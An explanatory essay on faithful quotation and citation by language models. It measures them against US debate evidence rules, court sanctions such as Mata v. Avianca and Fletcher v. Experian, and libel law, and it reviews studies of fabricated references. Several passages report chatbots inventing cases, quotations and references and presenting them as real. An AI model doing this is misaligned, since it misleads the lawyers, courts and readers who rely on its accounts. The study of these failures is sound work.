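# Faithful Quotation and Citation by Language Models, Judged by Debate Evidence Rules and Court Sanctions

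## What a quotation or citation promises, and who polices it

Writers usually bring another person's work into a text by quotation, paraphrase or citation. A quotation presents words as the source's own, normally inside quotation marks. A paraphrase restates a specific passage in other words. A citation points from a claim to the source said to support it. All three let a reader rely on a source without opening it, so communities that argue from sources have written rules about their misuse. In the United States, the rules are unusually detailed in competitive debate, where students win or lose on published evidence, and in the courts, where lawyers argue from earlier decisions. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now quote, paraphrase and cite too, and they commit faults that both sets of rules already cover.

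### One passage handled three ways

In June 2023, the federal judge P. Kevin Castel opened his ruling on invented case law in *Mata v. Avianca* by saying that he saw "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool for assistance". But he added that "existing rules impose a gatekeeping role on attorneys", who must make sure that what they file is accurate.

A writer who quotes the eight words about gatekeeping claims that they appear in the opinion in that order, which anyone can check by searching the text. The writer also implies that the judge is stating his own view, not setting out an argument in order to reject it, as judges often do, and that nothing nearby would change what the words convey. A text search can't confirm either implication. A lawyer who quoted "nothing inherently improper" and stopped before the "But" would have every word right and still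 mislead.

A writer who paraphrases vouches for the meaning of a particular passage, but not for its wording. The judge's passage could be paraphrased as saying that lawyers may use a dependable AI tool for help but still answer for the accuracy of their filings. Shortening this to "the judge approved of lawyers using AI" leaves out the original's word "reliable" and its whole second sentence.

A writer cites a source when she makes a claim in her own voice and adds a reference to support it. For example, she might write that lawyers must check the authorities an AI tool gives them, and cite *Mata v. Avianca*, volume 678 of the *Federal Supplement*, third series, page 443. She is asserting that the opinion exists, that the reference leads to it, and that something in it establishes her claim. Most readers will also assume that she has looked at it. If she cited the same opinion for the claim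 that most legal AI products invent cases, the reference would lead to a real opinion that doesn't support her, because ChatGPT was the only AI product Judge Castel made findings about.

### The card and the debate round

The National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA) organizes most competitive debate in secular American high schools. According to its *High School Unified Manual* (2026), it reaches more than 140,000 students and coaches a year. Policy debate is its most evidence-heavy format. *DebateSum* (Roush and Balaji, 2020) describes policy debate as having one very broad topic for the whole year, which debaters argue for and against an equal number of times over a tournament.

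Debaters speak from cards, which are prepared pieces of evidence. Each card has a headline claim, a full citation, and the source text with marks on the parts the debater will read aloud. The National Speech & Debate Association's *How to Cut Cards*, a handout for beginners, has students copy one or two paragraphs from an article, put the citation above them, underline the sentences that matter and shrink the rest to 8-point type. Students write the claim at the top in their own words, using one sentence at most. The sample card has the heading "Russia has interfered with peace around the world", followed by the words "Lantos in 2007 writes", a citation to remarks by the California congressman Tom Lantos at a House committee hearing, and three paragraphs of the remarks.

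A card holds a claim, a citation and a quotation, and each can fail separately. In the sample, an opponent would attack the claim. Lantos does speak of "global threats to peace", but his examples are Iran, the Balkans and the Caucasus, and "around the world" is the debater's phrase. Because the judge hears only the underlined part and the headline, the handout is too optimistic in telling students that nobody can accuse them of altering an author's intent if all the original wording is on the page.

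In the 187,386 cards that Roush and Balaji collected, the source text averaged 520 words, the underlined part 198 and the claim 14, and debaters often read aloud only a highlighted portion of the underlined text. They read it very fast, a practice they call spreading, because details of evidence usually decide rounds and having more evidence is an advantage. Few listeners could check a source at that speed, but the judge can review the cards before deciding, and the opponent can demand them.

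Under the NSDA's evidence rules, which a tournament document called *District-Specific Reminders* reprints in full, a debater must produce the original source or the relevant pages if the opponent or judge asks. For a printed source, that can mean the page in question and the ones before and after it. A debater need only say the author's last name and the year aloud, but the written citation must include everything from the author's full name and qualifications to the page number, as far as the source provides them. A debater who paraphrases must be as accurate as one who reads the entire text, and must be able to show the specific lines. The rules prohibit distortion, non-existent evidence, clipping and straw argument, and some of these violations can get a team disqualified from the tournament. Other leagues define a card more strictly. The NCFCA's *Cut and Formatted Evidence Card* treats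 an excerpt as incomplete without its surrounding context, normally to the edges of the paragraph.

Many debaters read out cards without ever having seen the sources. Summer debate camps pool their research and release it to everyone, and *OpenDebateEvidence* (2024) gathers more than 3.5 million pieces of evidence that high-school and college teams shared online. The NSDA rules allow this borrowing, but debaters "are responsible for the content and accuracy of all evidence they present". They therefore can't excuse a badly cut card by blaming the camp that cut it, and the same wording would rule out blaming a chatbot.

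### The signature and the duty of candor

Courts reach a similar result by requiring a signature. Under *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, at least one attorney of record must sign every filing, and a party without a lawyer signs personally. Whoever presents the filing certifies, among other things, that its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing that law. The person certifies this "to the best of the person's knowledge, information, and belief", after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances.

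The rule covers quotations and citations, though it doesn't mention them, because a legal argument depends on the cases it cites and, as Castel reasoned, a fake opinion is not existing law. The certification also applies after filing, because a lawyer who keeps arguing from a paper after learning that its cases do not exist is presenting it again. States have their own versions of the rule. The Oregon Court of Appeals (2025) relied on one when it sanctioned a lawyer whose brief contained nonexistent case law and a nonexistent quotation.

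Lawyers also owe a separate professional duty of candor. Under the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, which follows the common pattern, a lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court and must correct a material one made earlier. This duty depends on what the lawyer knows, whereas Rule 11 concerns the checking a lawyer did beforehand. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* explains that a lawyer must also tell the court about a controlling decision that goes directly against the client, even if the other side has missed it. The NSDA's evidence rules contain no similar duty, so a debater may leave the best contrary evidence for the opponent to find.

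Lawyers have also broken these rules without AI. *Persuasion Through Candor*, an article on appellate practice, says that lawyers with "alarming frequency" cite decisions that a higher court has reversed, quote dissents without identifying them as dissents, replace key text with ellipses and overstate holdings.

### From *Mata v. Avianca* to the Oregon notice

Accounts of court decisions on AI citations usually begin with *Mata v. Avianca*, the case that other courts cite. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls it "patient zero" and reports 289 citing decisions on one legal database and 265 on another. *Mata* was not quite the first, as Charlotin's running database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists earlier decisions from Brazil and Western Australia.

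Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air carriage. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, whose firm's research subscription had limited access to federal cases, asked ChatGPT to argue the opposite and then to supply cases. Judge Castel later wrote that "the chatbot complied by making them up". Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing on March 1, 2023, without reading any of the cases it cited. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. When the judge ordered copies, Schwartz and LoDuca submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had also written, and they did not admit where the cases came from until May 25. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and ordered letters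 sent to Mata and to the real judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

People remember that six of the decisions did not exist, but the opinion records other faults too. One of the invented decisions cited genuine cases, including a Supreme Court ruling that does not contain the words ChatGPT quoted from it. Castel also found that only one of the genuine cases in the lawyers' filing fully supported the point they cited it for, and one more did so in part.

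By May 17, 2026, Charlotin had logged 1,455 cases. Oregon's appellate judges were seeing enough of them that the chief judge of the state's Court of Appeals warned publicly in late April of "rapidly escalating" filings with fake content, as Government Technology's *Oregon Judge Calls Out Erroneous AI-Generated Court Filings* reported. The court's website already carried guidance. The Oregon Court of Appeals' *Notice Regarding Court Imposition of Sanctions for Submission of Fabricated Authority* requires anyone who prepares a filing with generative AI to verify that

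1. all the cases cited exist;
2. all quotations attributed to existing cases are in the cases cited;
3. all paraphrased propositions of law are "objectively reasonable in light of what the case actually says".

Neither the debate rules nor Rule 11 states the standard so simply. A clerk with a legal database can do the first check, and a text search can do most of the second, but the third requires someone to read the case. Under the "objectively reasonable" test, a lawyer may choose the reading that favours the client if a fair reader could also take it, but sincere belief does not excuse an untenable reading.

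Recent Oregon cases suggest that a court needs a citation to name a real case, quote it accurately and describe correctly what it stands for. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026) reproduces a ruling on a brief with at least 15 invented citations, at least nine invented quotations and inaccurate descriptions of what certain cases stand for. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the chief judge objected that the brief attributed made-up quotations and propositions of law to existing cases, errors that looking up the case names would not have exposed.

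The notice has gaps. It calls every fault "fabricated authority", including citing a genuine case for something it does not hold, although inventing a source and misdescribing one are different faults and are found in different ways. The three checks would not prevent the half-quotation from *Mata* that ends before the "But". They also do not expressly require the filer to have read the case, though it is hard to see how anyone could confirm the third item without reading it.

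### Three ways a model produces a citation

How well a model's citations do on these checks depends a good deal on where the model got them. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 research papers on how models cite sources. They mainly distinguish models that cite from their own parameters, the numerical weights learned in training, from models that use outside documents. Within the second group, it also matters whether the model receives the documents before or after it writes the answer.

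A model citing from memory looks nothing up. It generates a title, some authors and a year as it generates any other text, by continuing with what is probable. The most likely errors are a fabricated source and a real source with wrong details. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and had the models supply it without web search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes; for the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Even when the paper was real and the identifier worked, the author list was right only about half the time, usually because the model gave the correct first author and made up the others. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep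 Research Agents* (2026) treats invented citations as a separate kind of failure because the accompanying claim may well be true. Quoting from memory is also risky, since the model may have no reliable wording to reproduce unless the passage is well known.

Most research concerns the second route, in which the model is given text to work from. Either the user pastes in documents or a search program fetches them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The source then normally exists, and the likely errors are those further down the Oregon list: altered words, claims that go beyond the passage, and citations attached to the wrong document. Schreieder and colleagues point out that standard retrieval does not produce references by itself, so developers have to add a mechanism for them. The model also often sees only a paragraph-sized chunk, much as a debater may see only a card that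 somebody else cut, and the chunk won't show whether the author rejects the idea two pages later. Models can still invent material when they use retrieval. The UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools built this way. The products tested are now old, but in 2026 the Oregon Court of Appeals still warns lawyers not to assume that tools from established legal publishers cannot fabricate.

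In the third route, the model writes first and a second step looks for sources to attach, like a debater who writes the headline and then looks for a card to go under it. The sources are usually real if the second step searches a real collection, but a search by topic can easily return a document that does not establish the claim. Even a source that fully supports the text cannot have influenced what the model wrote, because it was found afterwards.

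Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared adding citations after writing with citing while writing. Human reviewers found similar rates of citations that were fake or outside the reference collection, 37% for citing afterwards and 41% for citing while writing. Retrieval made a much larger difference. On one fact-checking dataset, it raised the correctness score for citing while writing from 27% to 77%. Nearly all the tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems, but retrieval is probably important for those systems too. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes a variant of citing afterwards that traces a finished answer back to its sources using signals inside the model, such as attention patterns. This comes closer to showing which text the model actually used, but it takes more computation.

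## Sources that do not exist or cannot be produced

Under the NSDA's rules, a debater can commit a "non-existent evidence" violation with a source that exists. Rule 7.2.B covers four situations:

1. The debater cannot provide the original source, or the relevant pages, when an opponent, judge or tournament official asks.
2. The debater provides the source, but it does not contain the evidence cited.
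3. The debater paraphrases and has no original source against which anyone could check the paraphrase.
4. The debater has the source but declines to hand it over in time.

The first item covers an invented article, which nobody can produce, but also a genuine article that the debater has lost. The second covers a real source that lacks the words or facts attributed to it, like the Supreme Court ruling misquoted in *Mata v. Avianca*. The fourth applies only if the source exists. The judge never has to find that anyone made anything up. This suits a debate round because the judge has only minutes to decide and the debater is best placed to know where a card came from.

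A team that loses a round this way may escape disqualification if it brings the source to the tournament officials within 20 minutes, although the loss stands. The extra time helps only if the source exists. Lawyers who try to correct a filing can make it worse. Masnick (2026), in *ai hallucinations*, reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, caught citing fake cases in federal court, filed a corrected brief with more fake cases in it.

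The debate rule has a loophole because it accepts a published handbook or a debate camp's web page as an "original source". If a camp released a card from an article that a chatbot had invented, a debater could produce the camp's file and satisfy the wording of the first item. Debaters remain responsible for the validity of what they read, but the rules set no specific penalty for breaching that duty.

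Courts focus more narrowly on whether a cited case exists, probably because judicial opinions are public and a judge's staff can look them up without the lawyer's help. This is the first check in the Oregon notice, and none of its checks concerns producing a copy. A lawyer who cites a real case without having a copy at hand has not fabricated a source.

### Existence, location and details

A reader may be unable to find a source because it does not exist, because it is somewhere the reader can't reach, or because the reference describes it wrongly, and the failed search alone does not show which.

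A citation can pair a real title with invented coauthors. The work exists and a title search finds it, so only the details are wrong. The NSDA requires only the primary author's name in a written citation, so a card with the right first author and invented coauthors would comply. The error matters more in scholarship, because authorship is how researchers get credit.

A real title can also carry an identifier that leads to a different paper. One model that Topaz and colleagues tested gave the exact title of a study of cardiovascular fat tissue, but the number it gave from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, belonged to an article on orthodontics. A reader who follows the number will think the reference is fake, even though a search for the title will find the study. A debater who handed over the orthodontics article would have non-existent evidence under the second item, but could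 answer the charge by producing the cardiovascular study.

A dead link may once have led to a real page. The NSDA accepts a saved copy of a web page, but if a debater kept only the address, her evidence counts as non-existent, even if she read the page last month. Outsiders can sometimes check whether the page existed by using the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, though it has not captured everything.

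A debater who quotes a private letter from an expert can produce the letter and may cite it perfectly, but nobody else can look it up. The NSDA bars such letters but treats their use as a lesser offence, for which the judge may disregard the letter, count it against the debater or do nothing.

Researchers who count bad references have to make the same distinctions, and they make them differently. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, call any reference that they can't trace after an extensive search a "ghost citation". One example is a 2018 article on detecting malicious circuits in chips. A consistent group of researchers cites it, but no database holds it, and its volume and page numbers don't fit the journal. The team suspects that such references point to internal or restricted papers but still counts them as ghosts. This approach is closer to the debate rule than to the courts'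 question.

They also found 16 papers that cited AugMix, a well-known machine-learning method, under a title it never had. The wrong title probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference papers. The team classed the reference as an error because the work exists and any specialist could find it.

The hardest cases mix real and invented parts. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls a reference chimeric if its parts are plausible and partly real but together describe a publication that does not exist. One example has the correct identifier for a real paper, Self-Refine, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. İlter counts this reference as fabricated, but it could equally be called a real source with very bad details, since the identifier still leads to the paper.

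### What models supply when asked for a reference

In their biomedical test, run in April and July 2026, Topaz and colleagues treated the existence, location and details of a source separately. They tested 26 models from eight developers, dating from March 2023 to May 2026. To fill the gap in a passage, a model had to supply a title, authors, journal, year and either a PubMed number or a DOI, the permanent code that publishers attach to an article.

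In 50 of the 69 passages, the missing reference was itself a fabrication that the team had found in a published paper, so there was no right answer to restore. A model could still succeed by naming any real paper, because the team did not judge whether the paper suited the passage. The team sorted the 24,518 responses into four classes:

- **verifiable** (30.9%): the title matched a real paper and at least one identifier led to it;
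- **partial match** (12.0%): the title matched a real paper, but no identifier led to it;
- **fabricated** (55.4%): the title matched nothing in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar;
- **declined** (1.7%): the model refused to supply a reference.

Fabrication rates ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model that gave no verifiable references. When a developer had models of several sizes, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. The models worked from memory, without web search. For the 50 passages that had originally contained a fabricated reference, the models' titles bore little resemblance to the original fake, so they were not simply repeating fakes already in print.

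Among the verifiable references, the journal was right in 97.1% and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. A model could have avoided most of the author errors by naming the first author and writing "et al.", because that form received full credit.

Finding a paper and giving its details correctly seem to be separate abilities. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), but Opus 4.6 named the authors correctly in 78.7% of them and Sonnet 4.5 in 28.7%. Opus 4.6 did best overall but got every field right in only 54.6% of its responses. For the five models released in 2026, the combined figure was 31.8%.

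### How refusals change the rate

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, partly because it declined 52.1% of the time, explaining that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Among the references it did supply, the fabrication rate was 21.3% (10.2/47.9). Claude Sonnet 4.5 fabricated references in 13.0% of all responses and declined fewer than 3%, so its rate among supplied references was at most about 13.4%, lower than that of Opus 4.8.

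Opus 4.8 gave a fake reference in response to about one request in ten, which may be the figure that matters to someone choosing a model. A reader of a text written with the model's help sees only the references it supplied, and about one in five of those was fake.

The fabrication rate across all requests can mislead because a model that refused every request would score zero and be useless. The rate among answered requests can also mislead, because models may be answering different questions. If Opus 4.8 declined mostly the hard passages, its 21.3% comes from the easier ones, and the comparison with Sonnet 4.5 makes it look better than it should. A study should therefore report the refusal rate alongside the fabrication rate, as Topaz and colleagues do. For all 26 models together, the choice of rate hardly matters, because leaving out refusals raises it only from 55.4% to 56.3%.

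A model that has no source to consult should usually decline to give a citation. A debater with no card on a point can still argue it, and the judge will know that the argument has no evidence behind it.

### Why other studies report different rates

Two other studies from early 2026, Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* and one by Xu and colleagues, also asked models for references and checked them against databases.

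| | Topaz and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Naser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 26, from small to flagship | 13, from small to flagship | 10, mid-size and small |
| Subject | Biomedicine | 40 fields of computer science | Structural engineering, climate, biomedicine, AI |
| Request | One missing reference | Exactly 10, 20 or 30 references | At least eight papers, or a choice from a supplied list |
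| Counted as invented | Title in none of four indexes | No sufficiently similar title in databases or on the web | Combined title, author and year score below 80 out of 100 |
| Lowest and highest rate | 10.2% and 98.4% | 14.23% and 94.93% | 11.4% and 56.8% |

The prompts explain part of the difference. Xu and colleagues told the models to give exactly the number requested, with no empty list and no apologies, and asked for "realistic and credible references". If a model was asked for ten and could produce only six suitable papers, it had to invent four or break its instructions. The study therefore can't show how often a model would have declined, and its fabrication rates are probably higher than a user who allowed a short list would see. Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident exist, but also required a minimum number.

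The hallucination rates in Naser's audit under its strict matching rule are better read as rates of faulty references than of invented ones. The matching score gives 60% of its weight to the title and 20% each to authors and year, so a real paper cited with invented coauthors and a slightly wrong title can easily fall below the threshold of 80. Of the references labeled hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79. When Naser had a model with web search look up 75 references in that band, it classified 71 as genuine. Only 6.0% of the references labeled hallucinated resembled no indexed publication. Lowering the threshold to 65 narrows the range of hallucination rates to between 9.3% and 23.8%, with Claude Haiku 4.5 falling from 56.8% to 22.8%.

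The audit's hallucination rate was 74.1% for prompts asking for "recent" papers and 55.0% for "seminal" ones, but only about 42% over all 69,557 references. The overall rate is probably lower because it includes prompts where a model only had to choose from a list of candidate papers. If so, the headline rates understate how often these models fail the strict test when they cite from memory.

None of the models produced a citation in Naser's 3,030 control responses, but the control prompt told them not to cite anything. The result shows only that the models followed that instruction, so it does not support Naser's further conclusion that models invent references only because people ask for them.

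Because of these differences, the same model can do well in one test and badly in another, and no single number describes how often it invents sources. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the lowest rate in the *GHOSTCITE* test, 14.23%, but its rate was 28.9% under Naser's strict threshold, and Topaz and colleagues could verify only 45.4% of its references.

The studies do agree that models cite old and famous work most reliably. Xu and colleagues found that 27.61% of the references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. The invalid share also varied by field, from 28.80% in computational linguistics to 80.19% in digital libraries. In Naser's study, all ten models were less reliable on recent papers than on seminal ones. Recent papers are the most likely to be missing from a model's training data, and debaters and researchers are often looking for them.

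### Models that can search

Models that can search the web do not always do so. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, gave the same 1,000 user prompts to four models with web search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran searches on 825 of the prompts and GPT-5.3-chat on 140. These were everyday prompts, not requests for references, but a user who asks a chatbot with search for a source may still get one the model produced from memory.

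Xu and colleagues found no consistent benefit from turning on search and step-by-step reasoning together. The average rate rose from 52.65% to 54.78%, and GPT-5's from 42.54% to 58.97%. This is weak evidence against search, because the team accessed the models through an outside service whose settings may not have enabled the developers' own search tools.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* gives better evidence, although it tests web addresses rather than whole references, and mostly on models from 2025. The researchers tried each address that a model cited. If the page did not load, they checked the Wayback Machine and called the address stale if the archive had a copy and hallucinated if it did not. Across ten systems, 5% to 18% of addresses did not load, and 3% to 13% neither loaded nor had an archived copy. Some of the addresses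 counted as hallucinated may belong to real pages that the archive never captured.

Whether a dead address is stale or hallucinated suggests how the system came up with it. OpenAI's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes a long report, had 10.1% dead addresses, but about two-thirds of those had once existed, so it had probably found real pages through an out-of-date index. Four of OpenAI's simpler search models had no stale addresses, so every dead address they gave was apparently made up. Google's deep research agent had the highest rate of hallucinated addresses, 13.3%, and cited about 113 addresses per question.

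An invented address does not prove that the source is invented, because a model may have read a real article and then garbled its address. In that case, the error is in the location. The study did not measure how often the article cited with a bad address was real.

### Invented references in published papers

Invented references also get into print. Topaz and four colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers for a letter to *The Lancet*. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), in 2023 one paper in 2,828 cited a non-existent work, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

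Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in three preprint servers and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. They measured how many references had titles they could not match to any database, treated the rate before ChatGPT as the normal level of error, and counted the excess as invented. They estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

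In comparing the two studies, Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, report that the *Lancet* audit found 4,046 fabricated references between January 2023 and February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Much of the gap probably comes from coverage. Practical Neurology notes that the *Lancet* team left out references without PubMed identifiers and did not estimate how many fabrications it had missed. The statistical method used by Zhao and colleagues catches more, but it can't identify which references are invented, and anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would inflate the total.

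A failed search is, by itself, weak evidence that a citation was invented. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be resolved. In November he replaced that figure with 0.14%. The first audit had read references from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray characters broke genuine identifiers, and it had recovered no citations from 16 of the papers. The second used the papers' source files, never treated an unanswered query as proof that a work did not exist, and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012. The automatic search raised false alarms and also missed eight of the 13, which it classed as partial matches because their titles were close to those of real works.

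Hand-checked counts are smaller but still rising. A program by Xu and colleagues flagged 2,530 references in papers from eight AI and security conferences, and reviewers found 1,301 of them valid and 739 invalid. The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then reached 1.61% in 2025. Some untraceable references are therefore older than chatbots, so no single one can be blamed on a model without further evidence. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted three invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the main US conference on computing education and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

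Peer review catches few invented references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 of them in 53 papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

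## Altered or invented words inside quotation marks

Checking that a source exists does not show that it contains the words quoted from it. The quotation may be entirely invented, or it may be a real sentence with a word added, dropped or swapped. Debate officials and court judges treat both as faults, but they disagree about whether a change must affect the meaning to count.

### The debate rule on distortion

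The NSDA calls altered evidence "distortion". Under Rule 7.2.A in *District-Specific Reminders*, a debater commits distortion if words have been added to or deleted from a card and the change "significantly alters the conclusion of the author". The rule's example is adding or deleting "not". Adding any words without brackets is also distortion.

Only the first part requires the change to be material, meaning that it affects what a reader would take the source to say. Suppose an economist wrote "The tariff will not reduce imports". Dropping the "not" is distortion under the first part, because the economist now appears to conclude the opposite. Adding a word without brackets, as in "The new tariff will not reduce imports", is distortion under the second part, even if everyone knows that the tariff is new. Writing "The [new] tariff" avoids this. But inserting "[not]" into a sentence that never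 had it is still distortion under the first part, even with the brackets.

Replacing a word means deleting one and adding another, so a debater who changes "reduce" to "cut" without brackets has committed distortion, even though the sentence means the same thing. The rule covers any paraphrase placed inside quotation marks, however fair it is.

Read literally, the debate rules punish a harmless deletion more severely when the debater marks it than when she hides it. Rule 7.1.E bans ellipses inside a card unless the original has them. A debater may skip words when reading aloud, but they must stay on the page, where the opponent can see them. If she replaces ten harmless words with an ellipsis, she loses the round. If she cuts the same words without an ellipsis, she still breaks the requirement to keep them on the page, but the penalty clause mentions only the use of ellipses, and the cut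 isn't distortion unless it changes the conclusion. The rules can't be meant to favor hidden cuts, and an opponent could probably argue that the source does not contain the evidence as cited, which is the second kind of "non-existent evidence".

### The material-change test in libel law

Under American libel law, an alteration of any kind to a quotation can support a claim only if it is material. The leading case on quotations is the Supreme Court's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991). Jeffrey Masson, a psychoanalyst, had lost his job as projects director of the Sigmund Freud Archives. The journalist Janet Malcolm interviewed him and published a two-part article in *The New Yorker* in 1983, with long passages of his speech in quotation marks. The Court considered six passages, none of which appeared word for word in more than 40 hours of tape. Malcolm said she had also taken notes of unrecorded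 conversations, and Masson denied making the statements.

As a public figure, Masson had to show that Malcolm had knowingly or recklessly published something false. The Court therefore had to decide when a changed quotation is false. Masson argued that any change beyond correcting grammar or syntax made it false. Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, disagreed, because reporters who work from notes have to reconstruct what people said, and even those with a recording have to punctuate and tidy it. The lower court had protected any quotation that was a "rational interpretation" of the speaker's words. Kennedy rejected that rule too, because readers take quotation marks to mean that they are getting the speaker's own statement, and he thought the rule would let journalists attribute statements to people who hadn't made them.

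In Masson v. New Yorker Magazine (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a deliberate alteration of a speaker's words counts as a knowing falsehood only if it "results in a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement".

The majority compared each passage with the tapes and found that a jury could see a material difference in five of the six. The exception was about Masson's adopting an old family name, Moussaieff. On tape he said that he "just liked it", and in the article he said that "it sounded better", which the Court thought close enough. One of the other five was about a rude remark on psychoanalysis at the end of one of his lectures. On tape he said that he had included it because it was true and he really believed it. In the article he said, "I don't know why I put it in", which made him seem unable to explain his own lecture.

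Another of the five passages left out some of Masson's words. Malcolm quoted him as refusing to keep quiet about his dismissal when Kurt Eissler, the head of the archives, told him that silence was "the honorable thing to do". On the tape, Masson said Eissler had also told him that he would save face and might get his job back. Without those offers, Masson seems only to be refusing to act honourably, when he was also turning down a bargain.

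The majority's idea of meaning includes the fact that a person said something, as well as the truth of what was said. Malcolm quoted Masson predicting that analysts would call him the greatest analyst who ever lived, after Freud. Reporting that he boasted in this way can damage him whether or not the boast was true. A language model can therefore misquote someone with a true sentence if the person never said it.

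Justice White, joined by Justice Scalia, objected that a writer who attributes to a speaker words he knows the speaker did not use has already told a knowing falsehood. Under the majority's test, White complained, "the reporter may lie a little, but not too much". He pointed out that a writer who isn't sure of the exact words can leave out the quotation marks, and one who has a tape doesn't need to reconstruct them.

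White lost, but his argument suits language models better than the majority's. Kennedy was lenient because speech is difficult to turn into print. A model quoting from a document it has been given does not face that difficulty, and a model working from memory can always paraphrase. The stricter debate rule is therefore the better test of whether a quotation from a written source is accurate. Materiality is still useful for deciding how much an inaccuracy matters.

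The majority was also deciding a narrower issue than accuracy. Libel law compensates people for damage to their reputations, so a misquotation that does the speaker no harm needs no remedy. Even a harmful misquotation may go without a remedy. MTSU's *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a university web page on the case, reports that a jury later found some of the statements false and one defamatory, but decided they had not been written with the recklessness that libel requires.

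### *Fletcher v. Experian*

A judge who reads a brief relies on the quoted words themselves, whether or not a misquotation harms anyone's reputation. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026) sanctioned a lawyer for a brief with 16 fabricated quotations and did not discuss whether any of them misstated the law in the cited case. Among the fabrications, she listed a quotation attributed to the Supreme Court's *Fox v. Vice* that limited recovery to fees "that would not have been incurred but for the frivolous claim". That quotation probably didn't misstate the law, because *Fox* does set that limit in slightly different words.

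Robert Fletcher, who said he was a victim of identity theft, sued the credit agency Experian and the lender Bridgecrest. The trial judge found that Fletcher's lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, had not done even a minimal investigation before suing, and ordered Jaffer and his firm to pay about $33,000 of the other side's legal fees. Jaffer appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas. In January 2026 the judges threw out the fee order, partly because Jaffer had not had enough opportunity to defend his investigation.

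By then, however, they had read the reply brief, which Jaffer's colleague Heather Hersh had signed. In December 2025 they ordered her to explain the 16 quotations and five other misrepresentations. The reply brief attributed 15 of the quotations to nine real decisions, including four quotations to *Fox v. Vice*. It attributed the other, also invented, to Bridgecrest's own brief.

Three of the other misrepresentations were citations of real cases for points the judges could not find in them. In another, the brief said an earlier decision had reversed a sanction, when it had affirmed one. The last was a claim that nobody had ever served a formal Rule 11 motion, although Bridgecrest had.

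Hersh first told the court that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases", without mentioning AI. When the judges asked which versions, she named six services. The judges checked and found that Google Scholar has no case summaries that could have misled her, and that the summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw did not contain the quotations. The other two, Casetext and vLex, are generative AI products. When asked directly, Hersh admitted using AI. She said she had used it only to organize her arguments and break up long paragraphs, but the judges did not believe her. She continued to blame "paraphrased summaries" that she had mistaken for the courts' own language, though she never produced one.

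Even if true, that excuse would not have helped much, because a lawyer who copies a summary and presents it as the court's own wording has misquoted the court and could have caught the error by opening the cases. The judges concluded that AI had drafted much or all of the brief and that Hersh had taken no steps to verify it. They ordered her to pay $2,500 and said they would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

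Elrod also said that AI errors are now often "false quotes or statements of law attributed to real cases", which are harder to recognize than fake cases. She gave no figures, but the Oregon rulings are consistent with her observation.

### How the verbatim check works

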